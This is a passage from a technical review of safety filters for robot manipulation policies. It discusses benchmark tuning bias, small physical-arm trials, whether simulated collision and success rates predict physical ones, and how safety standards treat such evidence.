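Ordinary scenes also matter despite their low risk, because they are so common. With an exposure of one in 50, 9,800 of 10,000 tasks are ordinary. If 0.1% of these ended in a collision despite the filter, they would add about 10 collisions to VLPSA's 18, and the overall reduction would shrink from 89% to 83%. If the filter also stopped the robot unnecessarily in 1% of ordinary tasks, there would be 136 fewer collisions but 98 unfinished tasks. SafeLIBERO cannot measure either effect because it has no ordinary scenes, so a trial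 also needs to run the filter on unmodified tasks.

### Tuning on the benchmark

A filter has settings such as the barrier gain α, the safety margin and the override threshold. If a researcher tries many settings on a benchmark and reports the best result, part of that result is luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true collision rate of 10%, and the benchmark is equivalent to 148 independent episodes. Each measured rate then has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 rates will on average be about 5%, half the true rate. Running every setting from the same starting states makes the errors similar and reduces this effect, but the chosen setting may still suit those scenes better than others.

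The remedy is to tune on some scenes, fix the settings, and score the filter once on scenes not used for tuning. Holding back some layouts of each scene is not enough, because layouts of the same scene share furniture and an obstacle. *Your Model Already Knows* comes close to this remedy for one choice, its attention head, which it picked on one task family and then used on the other three. The choice of tasks can introduce the same bias. Bolla planned two of his three RoboCasa tasks ahead but picked the third, the coffee-machine task, after an exploratory run, and that task produced most of the filter's gain on RoboCasa.

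The policy under the filter may also be overfitted to the benchmark. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that LIBERO success rates above 90% largely reflect memorised responses to the training tasks. This could bias a filter trial in either direction. A policy that repeats memorised motions is easier to predict, which may help a filter tuned on those motions. But it may also perform poorly once the filter pushes the arm off its usual path, so the same filter could reduce task success less with a policy that generalises better.

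## Trials of safety filters on physical robots

Researchers have also run several of these filters on physical arms. Four of the trials report counts or rates. These four ran 15 to 50 episodes per condition, which is enough to detect only large effects. The physical results agree in direction with the simulated ones, although the tasks, and sometimes the arm, differ.

| Filter and physical arm | Episodes per condition | Outcome | Physical, no filter | Physical, filter | Simulated, no filter | Simulated, filter |
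|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-link shield, SO-101 | 16 | Arm touches a moving obstacle | 69% | 19% | 54% | 13% |
| Latent safety filter, Franka | 15 | Spill (physical) or toppled block (simulated) | 73% | 27% | 36% | 20% |
| PACS, Franka | 30 per task and policy | Task success | 79% | 80% | 70% | 69% |
| TAIL-Safe, Franka | 50 per task | Task success on two tasks | 25%, 20% | 100%, 100% | 20%, 23% | 100%, 100% |

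### Avoiding obstacles

Agarwal tested the multi-link shield on an SO-101, a small, low-cost arm, although his simulations used the larger Franka Panda. Controlled by the π0.5 policy, the arm attempted four placement tasks, such as putting a sugar cube in a cup, while a person carried a bottle or a box across its path. It attempted each task four times with the shield and four times without. Observers recorded that the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. The object reached its target in 11 episodes with the shield and 13 without it.

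These counts don't include safe successes, but they limit how many there could have been. With the shield, between 8 (11 − 3) and 11 placements were free of contact. Without it, between 2 and 5 were. The shield therefore increased the number of safe successes in this sample, whichever episodes had the contacts.

If chance alone divided the 14 episodes with contact between the two groups of 16, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11, in either direction, would be about 0.011 by Fisher's exact test. The same test gives a probability of about 0.69 for the difference in placements, so the trial is consistent with no loss of task success but also with a substantial loss.

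The p-value of 0.011 assumes independent episodes, but the four episodes of each task share the same objects, instruction and approximate obstacle position. If the tasks are the unit of analysis, as scenes were in Agarwal's simulated trials, there are only 2⁴ = 16 ways to swap the labels. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is then 2/16 = 0.125, even if the shield reduced contact in every task. Repeating the same four tasks more times would not lower this minimum.

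The person carrying the obstacle is another source of dependence, because their path varies between episodes and may also change if they know the shield is on. Agarwal mentions no blinding, and he reports the counts without the paired tests he used in simulation because the trial was small and the obstacle was carried by hand. The physical reduction in contact, 73%, is close to the 76% in simulation, but with so few episodes this could be a coincidence. The 95% Wilson interval for 3 contacts in 16 episodes is 7% to 43%.

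Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on a Franka Panda with two tasks, each at two levels of difficulty. They used a version of π0.5 suited to this hardware, without further training. Their video shows the unfiltered policy hitting the obstacles and AEGIS steering the arm around them. They describe this as consistent with their simulated results, but they report no rates or number of attempts, so the video doesn't show how often the filter works on a physical arm.

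Wilkinson and colleagues also describe trials on a physical robot without reporting rates. They trained π0.5 on 430 demonstrations in which a person operated a Franka FR3 to put a banana in a bowl, with no obstacles present. On a cluttered table, the unfiltered arm completed the task but hit several objects, and with VLPSA it completed the task without a collision. In a longer run, the arm placed the banana twice even though a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace.

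Throughout that run, the barrier value h stayed positive for every part of the arm. As with the similar plot for AEGIS, this shows only that the filter enforced its own constraint, not that the sensors detected every obstacle.

### Preventing spills and failed grasps

The physical trial of the latent safety filter tested two policies on an open bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately made one policy unsafe by training it on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. They had sealed the opening from the inside, so the demonstrations contained no spills that could have taught the policy to avoid this grasp. The filter reduced this policy's spills from 11 of 15 runs to 4 of 15 (p is about 0.027 by Fisher's exact test, if the runs were independent).

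The remaining spills were also smaller. The unfiltered policy often spilled about 85% of the bag's contents. With the filter, three of the four spills involved a single sweet, and the worst lost 24% of the contents. The other policy had learned to grasp the bag safely by the middle, and it spilled one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one without. The filter therefore did not noticeably interfere with a good policy, but it had almost no spills to prevent. A robot with a good policy would gain much less from the filter than the headline 64% reduction in spills.

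Nakamura and colleagues counted only runs in which the robot grasped the bag, so the trial does not show whether the filter caused missed grasps. Nor does it test whether the filter used in simulation works on a physical robot, because they trained a different type of world model for the physical task. They trained that model on 1,300 recordings from the physical arm, 150 of which showed spills, and labelled the failures by hand.

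Nakamura and colleagues then took a motion known to cause a spill and replayed it with unfamiliar bags. The filter prevented spills from bags of the same sweets in two other colours, and from the original bag on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of chocolate sweets in stiffer, more papery bags. In one case it started to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. The researchers suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar to the old one, and the world model wrongly predicted that they would move the same way.

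Ahmed and Begum tested TAIL-Safe on a Franka arm with the same two tasks and range of object positions as in their reconstructed scene, running 50 trials per condition. Success rose to 100% on both tasks without any adjustment to the filter for the physical robot. The filter made 0.80 and 0.85 corrections per episode, compared with 0.63 and 0.70 in simulation. Ahmed and Begum attribute the difference to sensor noise.

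The agreement between simulation and the physical trial is impressive, but the trial did not test the policy on raw camera images. The system updates a reconstructed scene from a wrist camera and gives the policy rendered views of it, which removes some of the visual difference between simulation and reality that a physical trial would normally test. One rate must contain an error, since 25.0% of 50 episodes is 12.5 episodes. As in simulation, the trial measures task success, not damage.

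### Working next to people

Römer and colleagues tested PACS, the filter that brakes along the policy's intended path, on a Franka FR3 in three tasks with people. In the sorting task, the robot put red blocks in a box while a person took green ones from the same table. In the handover task, it took blocks from a moving hand, and in the feeding task, it put a fork into a mouth. For the feeding trials they counted, they used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. They also filmed a feeding test with a person.

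The sorting task required the arm to be at rest before any contact. The other two tasks limited the arm's kinetic energy to 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for one that could be trapped, and 0.001 joules near the eye. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so if the moving part of the arm had an effective mass of 2 kg, these limits would allow speeds of about 51, 12 and 3 cm/s.

Römer and colleagues ran a diffusion policy on all three tasks and the VLA SmolVLA on the handover. Across these four combinations, task success averaged 79% without the PACS filter and 80% with it. Without the filter, every episode contained a safety violation, and the robot was in violation at 56% of time steps. There were no violations with PACS.

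A violation here means that the region the robot could reach overlapped the region the person could reach, while the robot was moving or carried more energy than the limit allowed. An arm that passes close to a hand at speed can violate this rule without touching it. PACS uses the same calculation to decide when to brake, so the absence of violations shows that the filter enforced its rule in real time, but not that the assumptions behind the rule are correct. For example, the assumed limit on how fast a hand moves could be too low. An independent test would need to measure actual contacts, for instance with a force sensor on a dummy hand.

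Even by this rule, the sample is small. There are 30 episodes for each of the four combinations, and 120 episodes without a violation would rule out a violation rate above about 2.5% at 95% confidence, assuming the episodes are independent.

### Removing the arm from its own sensor data

A depth sensor pointed at the workspace also detects the robot. If the filter treats part of the arm as an obstacle, it calculates a clearance of zero and either tries to move the arm away from itself or finds no permitted action. Unlike a simulator, a physical sensor cannot label the points that belong to the arm.

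Wilkinson and colleagues solve this with the sample points that VLPSA already spreads over the arm. The program discards every sensor reading within a set distance of one of these points. That distance includes an extra 2 cm to allow for depth noise, small shifts in the sensors' calibration and arm movement during a laser scan. To deal with noisy readings near the arm's outline, the program also ignores camera readings in an ellipse stretched along the line of sight, because a stereo camera locates a point accurately in the image but not in depth. It ignores laser readings in the "shadow" behind the arm as well.

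The mask could also remove a real obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues note that it discards no useful information as long as no obstacle starts inside the masked zone and the robot keeps its distance from obstacles. But if a hand enters the zone faster than the arm can retreat, the program may erase the hand from the map when the hand is closest to the robot. To reduce blind areas, the program masks each sensor separately, so another sensor can still detect an object in that region. The setup had two laser scanners and two stereo cameras.

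The other obstacle trials used fewer sensors. In simulation, AEGIS combined depth images from the front and back of the scene, but on the physical arm Hu and colleagues built the barrier from a single external camera. One camera cannot measure the far side of an obstacle, so an ellipsoid fitted to the visible points may not enclose all of it. Simulated trials with two noiseless views would underestimate this error. Wilkinson and colleagues also list hidden surfaces as a limitation of their system, even though it has four sensors.

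### Delay and tracking error

In most simulated trials, the scene stands still while the policy and the filter compute, but a physical obstacle keeps moving. On the laptop that controlled Agarwal's SO-101, the barrier calculation takes about 2 milliseconds and an optical-flow update about 3, but each call to the policy takes 177 milliseconds. If the robot waits for the policy after every ten actions, an obstacle moving at 50 mm/s travels 9 mm during each pause, and a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 89 mm. At the start of an episode, naming and detecting the obstacle takes another 1.6 seconds.

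Faster perception usually requires a coarser map. Wilkinson and colleagues measured the full computing time for a workspace 2.4 m on each side. With 1 cm cells everywhere, one update took 262 milliseconds, long enough for a hand moving at 1 m/s to travel 26 cm. With 3 cm cells, an update took 6.5 milliseconds. They therefore use 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells around the task, which takes 8.5 milliseconds.

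Sensors add their own delay. The laser scanners deliver at most 20 scans per second, so an object at 1 m/s can move 5 cm between scans. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can only handle obstacles up to a certain speed. Even with a fully up-to-date map, a fast enough obstacle would require the arm to retreat faster than its motors allow. TAIL-Safe has a similar sensing delay because it updates its perception scores ten times per second but sends commands 20 times per second, so some decisions rely on scores from an earlier control step.

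Tracking error is the difference between the motion the filter approves and the motion the arm makes. If an arm took 50 milliseconds to respond to a new command, a gripper moving at 0.2 m/s would travel another centimetre before it slowed. That is half of the 2 cm clearance at which the barrier in the first section allows that speed. The guarantees of PACS and VLPSA both depend on keeping this error small, but neither paper reports how large it was on the physical arm. Without that measurement, it is hard to tell whether an approved motion was really safe or the margin happened to absorb the error.

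### Scoring policies without a filter

Two of the benchmarks that score recorded episodes also include trials on physical robots, but these test policies without a filter. Fan and colleagues labelled episodes on an SO-101 from video and again found tasks completed unsafely. They also list a Franka arm alongside the 200 simulated tasks in *ManiGuard*. Such trials can confirm that policies complete tasks unsafely outside simulation, but not whether a filter prevents this.

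Video of a physical trial records less than a simulator does. It shows a bottle falling or an object slipping, but not whether a contact force reached 150 N or 250 N. Evaluators can therefore check the rules on tilting, dropping and displacement fairly easily, but they need additional sensors to check the force rules.

### Whether filters rank the same in both settings

Römer and colleagues compared PACS with a barrier filter both in simulation and on the physical arm, and PACS had the higher task success each time:

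| | Barrier filter | PACS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of three robomimic tasks | 4% | 69% | 65 points |
| Physical arm, sorting next to a person | 43% | 80% | 37 points |

The physical rates correspond to 13 and 24 successes in 30 episodes each, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.007 by Fisher's test, again assuming independence). The physical trial also supports the paper's explanation for the difference. The paper plots the gripper's path over the region covered by the training demonstrations. With PACS, the gripper stayed on the intended path and slowed down near the person. The barrier filter often pushed the gripper outside the region, and the policy then had trouble recovering.

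The barrier filter's success rate was ten times as high on the physical arm as in simulation, so simulation poorly predicted the size of PACS's advantage. But the tasks, policy inputs and moving obstacles all differed, so the change cannot be attributed to the simulator alone. Römer and colleagues compare the filters only by task success and give no violation rate for the barrier filter in either setting, so their results cannot show whether the filter that is safer in simulation is also safer on the physical arm. The advantage that Beaudin and colleagues report for *X-Safe* in both settings is also in task performance.

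The physical trials of AEGIS, VLPSA and the multi-link shield each compared one filter with an unfiltered policy, so they do not test the SafeLIBERO rankings. A direct comparison on a physical robot would be feasible for some pairs of filters. If collision rates on a physical arm matched those in the simulated trials by Wilkinson and colleagues (27.0% for AEGIS and 8.8% for VLPSA), about 66 independent episodes with each filter would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. AEGIS and the multi-link shield differed by less than 4 percentage points on static obstacles in Agarwal's simulations, and detecting that difference would take nearly 2,300 episodes with each filter.

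## Whether simulated scores predict physical ones

Physical trials of safety filters are small because people have to run each episode and reset the scene by hand. If simulated scores predicted physical ones, simulation could replace much of that work. Researchers test this by running the same policies in a simulator and on a physical robot, in scenes that match as closely as possible, and comparing the scores. The scores often agree well on task success. There is much less evidence on safety violations, and one detailed comparison found almost no agreement.

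### Measuring agreement

The Pearson correlation r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. For policies with physical scores R_i and simulated scores S_i, whose averages are R̄ and S̄,

r = Σ(R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √(Σ(R_i − R̄)² × Σ(S_i − S̄)²).

The Pearson correlation coefficient is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line.

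*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). The rank violation for two policies is the difference between their physical scores if the simulated scores put them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. MMRV is the average of each policy's largest rank violation. A value of 0 means the simulated ranking is correct.

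Here are four invented policies:

| Policy | Physical success | Simulated success | Largest rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 0 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0.10 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0.10 |
| D | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The scores average 52.5% on the physical robot and 45% in simulation, which gives r = 0.145 / √(0.1875 × 0.13) = 0.93. C scores higher than B in simulation, but B scores 10 points higher on the physical robot, so MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 4 = 0.05.

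Both values look good, but a researcher using the simulated scores to choose between B and C would pick the worse policy. The correlation is high mainly because A is much better than D. Li and colleagues warn that when all the policies perform about equally well, small differences in score can change r drastically. Neither measure depends on the overall level of the simulated scores, so halving every simulated rate would not change r or MMRV.

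### SIMPLER

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes modelled on two physical set-ups, one with a Google robot and one with a WidowX arm. They aimed to make the simulation realistic enough to show which of two policies is better, without copying every detail. They say explicitly that it should not replace physical evaluation.

In one study, researchers tried to reduce two differences between simulation and reality. To match the arm's motion, they replayed recorded actions in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated gripper followed the recorded path. To match the scene's appearance, they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied colours and textures from photographs onto the objects and the arm.

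The next table gives averages over three Google robot tasks and six policies. The first row shows how far a policy's actions differ from those in held-out demonstrations, a common shortcut that needs no simulator.

| Method of predicting physical success | Pearson r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out demonstrations | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| SIMPLER, randomised appearance | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| SIMPLER, matched appearance | 0.924 | 0.056 |

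The six policies include versions of Google's RT-1 from the beginning and end of its training. This wide range of ability makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

SIMPLER also predicted how changes to the scene affect a policy. New patterned table surfaces lowered success by 25% on the physical robot and 24% in simulation, while new plain colours lowered it by 4% and 2%. But the results depend on matching the simulated robot carefully to the physical one. Poorly chosen joint settings raised MMRV on a can-grasping task from 0.031 to 0.100, and recolouring the simulated arm raised one policy's success, that of Octo-Base, from 0% to 29.3%.

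Changing the objects' mass and friction altered success rates by up to 15% but left the correlation high. A shift of that size is acceptable when ranking policies of very different ability, but it is a problem for a filter trial that depends on a difference of a few percentage points.

A simulator that doesn't copy a particular physical set-up can be much worse at predicting physical scores. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared simulated and physical performance on four tasks. The correlation was −0.475 with a general-purpose benchmark and 0.895 with simulations built to resemble the physical experiments. SafeLIBERO is closer to the general-purpose benchmark, because its scenes don't model a particular physical table. The good results for SIMPLER are therefore weak evidence that SafeLIBERO scores predict physical ones.

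### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

Building SIMPLER's scenes took manual work, and its tasks mostly involve rigid objects. Later projects try to remove these limits. *PolaRiS* (2025) scans a real scene and turns it into a simulated one with Gaussian splatting, the technique that TAIL-Safe also uses. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) starts from a phone scan of the workspace and adds models of deformable objects. *SimFoundry* (2026) automates scene construction.

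*SceneRig* (2026) needs only one photograph. Over ten combinations of policy and task, it had an MMRV of 0.04, compared with 0.11 for *SimFoundry*. But each physical success rate comes from only ten episodes, so one or two different outcomes could change the ranking. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

The reconstruction method can greatly affect how well simulated scores predict physical ones. *ReVeal* (2026) reconstructed the same workspaces in three ways and tested three VLAs in each version. The correlations between simulated and physical success were 0.773, 0.850 and 0.960. With the best method, the average error in the success rate was 5 percentage points and MMRV was 0.102.

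Both papers pool several tasks when they calculate agreement, which can make a simulator look better at comparing policies than it is. If one task is easy and another is hard both in simulation and on the physical robot, the pooled correlation will be high even if the simulator cannot show which policy is better at either task.

A researcher also needs to know in advance whether a new reconstruction is good enough to support reliable comparisons. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) notes that no validated quality score yet identifies such reconstructions, and examines whether measures of image quality could. Those measures would still leave out mass and friction, which a photograph does not show.

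### Learned video simulators

A world model that predicts video from the robot's cameras can act as a simulator without 3D models or a physics engine. The policy chooses actions based on the predicted images, the world model predicts the images that follow, and the cycle repeats. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) surveys a growing number of projects that evaluate policies this way.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team ran one of the larger tests, reported in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team adapted Veo 2, a text-to-video model, to predict four camera views from the robot's commanded poses. It then compared the predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials on a two-armed robot. The trials covered five tasks and eight versions of a policy. For familiar scenes, the team used 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched each predicted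 8-second episode and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

In familiar scenes, predicted and physical success had a strong linear correlation, but the predicted rates were too low. The team also edited the starting images to change the background, add a small or large soft toy, or introduce an unfamiliar object to pick up, and built the same scenes physically. For the best policy, the correlation across these changes was 0.86 and MMRV was 0.06, although four kinds of change are few for estimating a correlation. The model correctly predicted that toys would affect success least and unfamiliar objects most.

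The same method can test situations that would be dangerous to set up. The team generated scenes that combined a hazard with an ambiguous instruction. In one scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was nearby, and the predicted video showed the gripper touching the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team reproduced both scenes with physical props and observed the same unsafe behaviour.

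These tests show that a video model can be used to find real hazards before anyone is at risk. The team reports examples instead of violation rates, so the tests don't show how often the policy behaves unsafely. They also don't show how many hazards the model missed. The team lists contact with small objects as a weakness, and in one video a new object suddenly appeared while the gripper was handling another.

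Other video models instead overestimate success. *BridgeV2W* (2026) found that its model still showed a successful grasp after small deviations that made the physical robot fail. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that its comparison models often turned failed grasps into completed tasks. On average, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would have a predicted rate of about 18%. Training on matched examples of different actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although the "true" outcomes in this test came from a physics simulator.

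Showing a failed grasp as a success is a serious error in safety evaluation because it can hide a violation. For example, a video model may show a glass arriving safely on the shelf when the real glass would slip from the gripper. The bias can go in either direction, so researchers have no standard correction to apply to a new video model.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation among these studies, 0.983, with an MMRV of 0.002. It covers six policies, each with the same 90 test sessions. The video model received the first image and the policy's action sequence, and GPT-5 judged the predicted video. The policy did not respond to the predicted images, so the test shows only that the model can predict the outcome of known actions. If a safety filter changed one of those actions, the policy would see something different and act differently, so the rest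 of the recorded sequence would no longer apply.

### A comparison of violation rates

All the correlations so far concern task performance, but Peng and colleagues also correlated violation rates. They tested three fine-tuned VLAs, π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6, in simulation and on a physical Franka arm. In the clutter task, the robot had to retrieve an object from crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the cabinet task, it had to open a drawer without knocking over objects in the way.

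Each policy ran 30 episodes per task in a familiar scene and 30 in altered scenes, where either the target looked different or the objects had moved. The 12 combinations of policy, task and scene produced 360 simulated and 360 physical episodes. Across these combinations, the correlation between simulated and physical rates was 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for safe success and 0.09 for violations.

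Adding the unsafe successes and unsafe failures gives the number of episodes with a violation, out of 30:

| Scene | π0.5, simulated | π0.5, physical | π0, simulated | π0, physical | GR00T, simulated | GR00T, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, familiar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, altered | 0 | 17 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Cabinet, familiar | 6 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| Cabinet, altered | 4 | 19 | 6 | 14 | 9 | 4 |

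In the altered clutter scenes, the simulated robot never broke a rule, but the physical robot broke one in 53 of 90 episodes. In the altered cabinet scenes, π0.5 had the fewest violations in simulation and the most on the physical arm, while the reverse was true for GR00T. The correlation is 0.02 for the six cabinet combinations alone, so the zeros in the clutter task are not the only reason it is low.

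Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. Their claim about which policy is safer holds for safe-success rates, since the three policies ranked the same in simulation and on the physical robot for each task and type of scene. It doesn't hold for violations, since only two of the six differences between policies in simulation went the same way on the physical robot.

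Simulated and physical scores can correlate well for safe success even when they do not for violations, because a policy that rarely finishes the task also rarely finishes it safely. The simulated clutter task had no violations, so safe success was the same as task success. A high correlation for safe success is therefore weak evidence that a simulator predicts harm.

The correlation of 0.09 is imprecise because it rests on only twelve points. Even if they were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.6. The physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and an operator judged the physical episodes while automata scored the simulated ones. These differences could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of the gap between 0 and 53 violations.

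None of these policies had a safety filter. A direct test would run several filters in matched simulated and physical scenes and compare how much each one reduced violations.

### Why safety results may not carry over

Even a perfect correlation between simulated and physical collision rates would not make the simulated rates accurate. Suppose the physical rate is always five times the simulated one:

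| Policy | Simulated collision rate | Physical collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% |
| B | 4% | 20% |
| C | 6% | 30% |
| D | 8% | 40% |

The ranking is correct, so MMRV is 0, and r is exactly 1. But if the robot's owner accepts a collision rate of at most 5%, policies A and B pass in simulation and no policy passes on the physical robot.

There is no reason to expect the factor of five to apply to a policy with a filter, because a filter changes where the arm goes. If the factor differs, simulation will get even the filter's relative benefit wrong. Suppose an unfiltered policy drives the gripper 5 cm into the space where the milk carton stands. The gripper hits the carton in simulation and in reality, even if the carton is shifted by 1 cm.

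Suppose a filter steers the gripper past the carton with 1 cm to spare. In simulation, it prevents 100% of collisions. On the physical arm, calibration and tracking errors shift the gripper relative to the carton. If these errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, they exceed the clearance in about 16% of episodes, so the filter prevents about 84% of collisions. Task success might not change, since a bowl that lands 1 cm off target is still on the plate.

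Contact also affects violations more than it affects task success, and simulated contact forces are among the least reliable outputs of a physics engine. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), a study of robot navigation, shows how this can mislead an evaluation. Its simulated robots had learned to slide along walls after hitting them, which gave them shortcuts that did not exist in reality. The correlation between simulated and physical success rose from 0.18 to 0.844 after the researchers tuned the simulator's settings. In *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots* (2024), the researchers suspect that their physics engine affected results on speed and collision force when they moved to a physical robot arm.

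Rare violations are also hard to measure in a small number of episodes. A robot that collides in 1% of episodes has a 74% chance of having no collisions in 30 episodes. Since most counts would be zero, a validation study the size of Peng and colleagues' could neither confirm nor refute a simulator's predictions.

### Correcting simulated rates with physical trials

A simulator with a known error can still be useful. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated episodes with a few physical ones by prediction-powered inference. The researcher runs n scenes both physically and in simulation, and N further scenes only in simulation. If Y_i is the physical score in a paired scene, f_i is the simulated score in the same scene, and f_j is the score in one of the additional scenes, the estimate of the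 physical average is

(1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i).

The first term is the average of the additional simulated scores. The second, called the rectifier, is the simulator's average error in the paired scenes. Adding it removes the bias, provided the paired and additional scenes are random samples of the same kind.

Suppose a robot with a filter collides in 9% of 10,000 simulated episodes. In 50 paired scenes, it collides 8 times physically (16%) and 5 times in simulation (10%). The corrected estimate of the physical collision rate is 9% + (16% − 10%) = 15%.

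The precision of the corrected estimate depends on whether simulated and physical collisions happen in the same scenes. If four scenes have a collision in both settings, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the 50 physical episodes alone. Reaching 4.4 points without simulation would take about 70 physical episodes. But if only one scene has a collision in both settings, the standard error is 6.6 points, and the physical episodes alone give a more precise estimate.

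Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each episode from 0 to 1 according to how much of the task the robot completed, and used 60 paired evaluations at a time. For a diffusion policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, the correlation between paired scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated evaluations narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of physical trials needed for the same precision by more than 25%.

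For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The robot, policy and simulator were the same, so a simulator that helps with one set of scenes can be useless for a slightly different set.

More simulation cannot make up for a poor match between simulated and physical scores. In the π0 test, the main method gained almost nothing beyond 5,000 additional simulated evaluations, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 physical ones. The guarantee also requires the additional scenes to resemble the physical ones statistically. In these experiments, the additional objects came from RoboCasa's library rather than the physical collection, so this condition held only approximately.

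The method has not been shown to work for violation rates, and rare violations would be hard to estimate. If 50 paired scenes contain no collisions either in simulation or on the physical robot, the rectifier is zero. By the rule of three, however, the physical collision rate could still be as high as about 6%, no matter how many simulated episodes are available.

### What safety rules accept as evidence

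Official safety rules address the machine as a whole. Kim and colleagues name ISO 10218 as one of the industrial standards that govern physical robot safety. One part covers robots, and another covers the complete applications in which they are installed. The 2025 edition incorporates the guidance on contact between people and robots from ISO/TS 15066. For applications that rely on limiting contact force, it treats force and pressure as quantities to measure on the physical robot, using a device that imitates how the human body yields. Simulation can help engineers choose which contacts to measure, but a simulated force does not count as such a measurement.

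In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks and document how the machine meets essential safety requirements. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to ensure a safety function. It is unclear whether this wording covers a learned safety filter whose network is fixed after training.

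A manufacturer could include simulated trials in its documentation, for example to show which hazards the designers considered and how they chose the filter's settings. To use a simulated collision rate as evidence of a low physical rate, the manufacturer would also need physical trials of the same filter, since a good correlation between simulated and physical task success does not show that the simulated collision rate is accurate.
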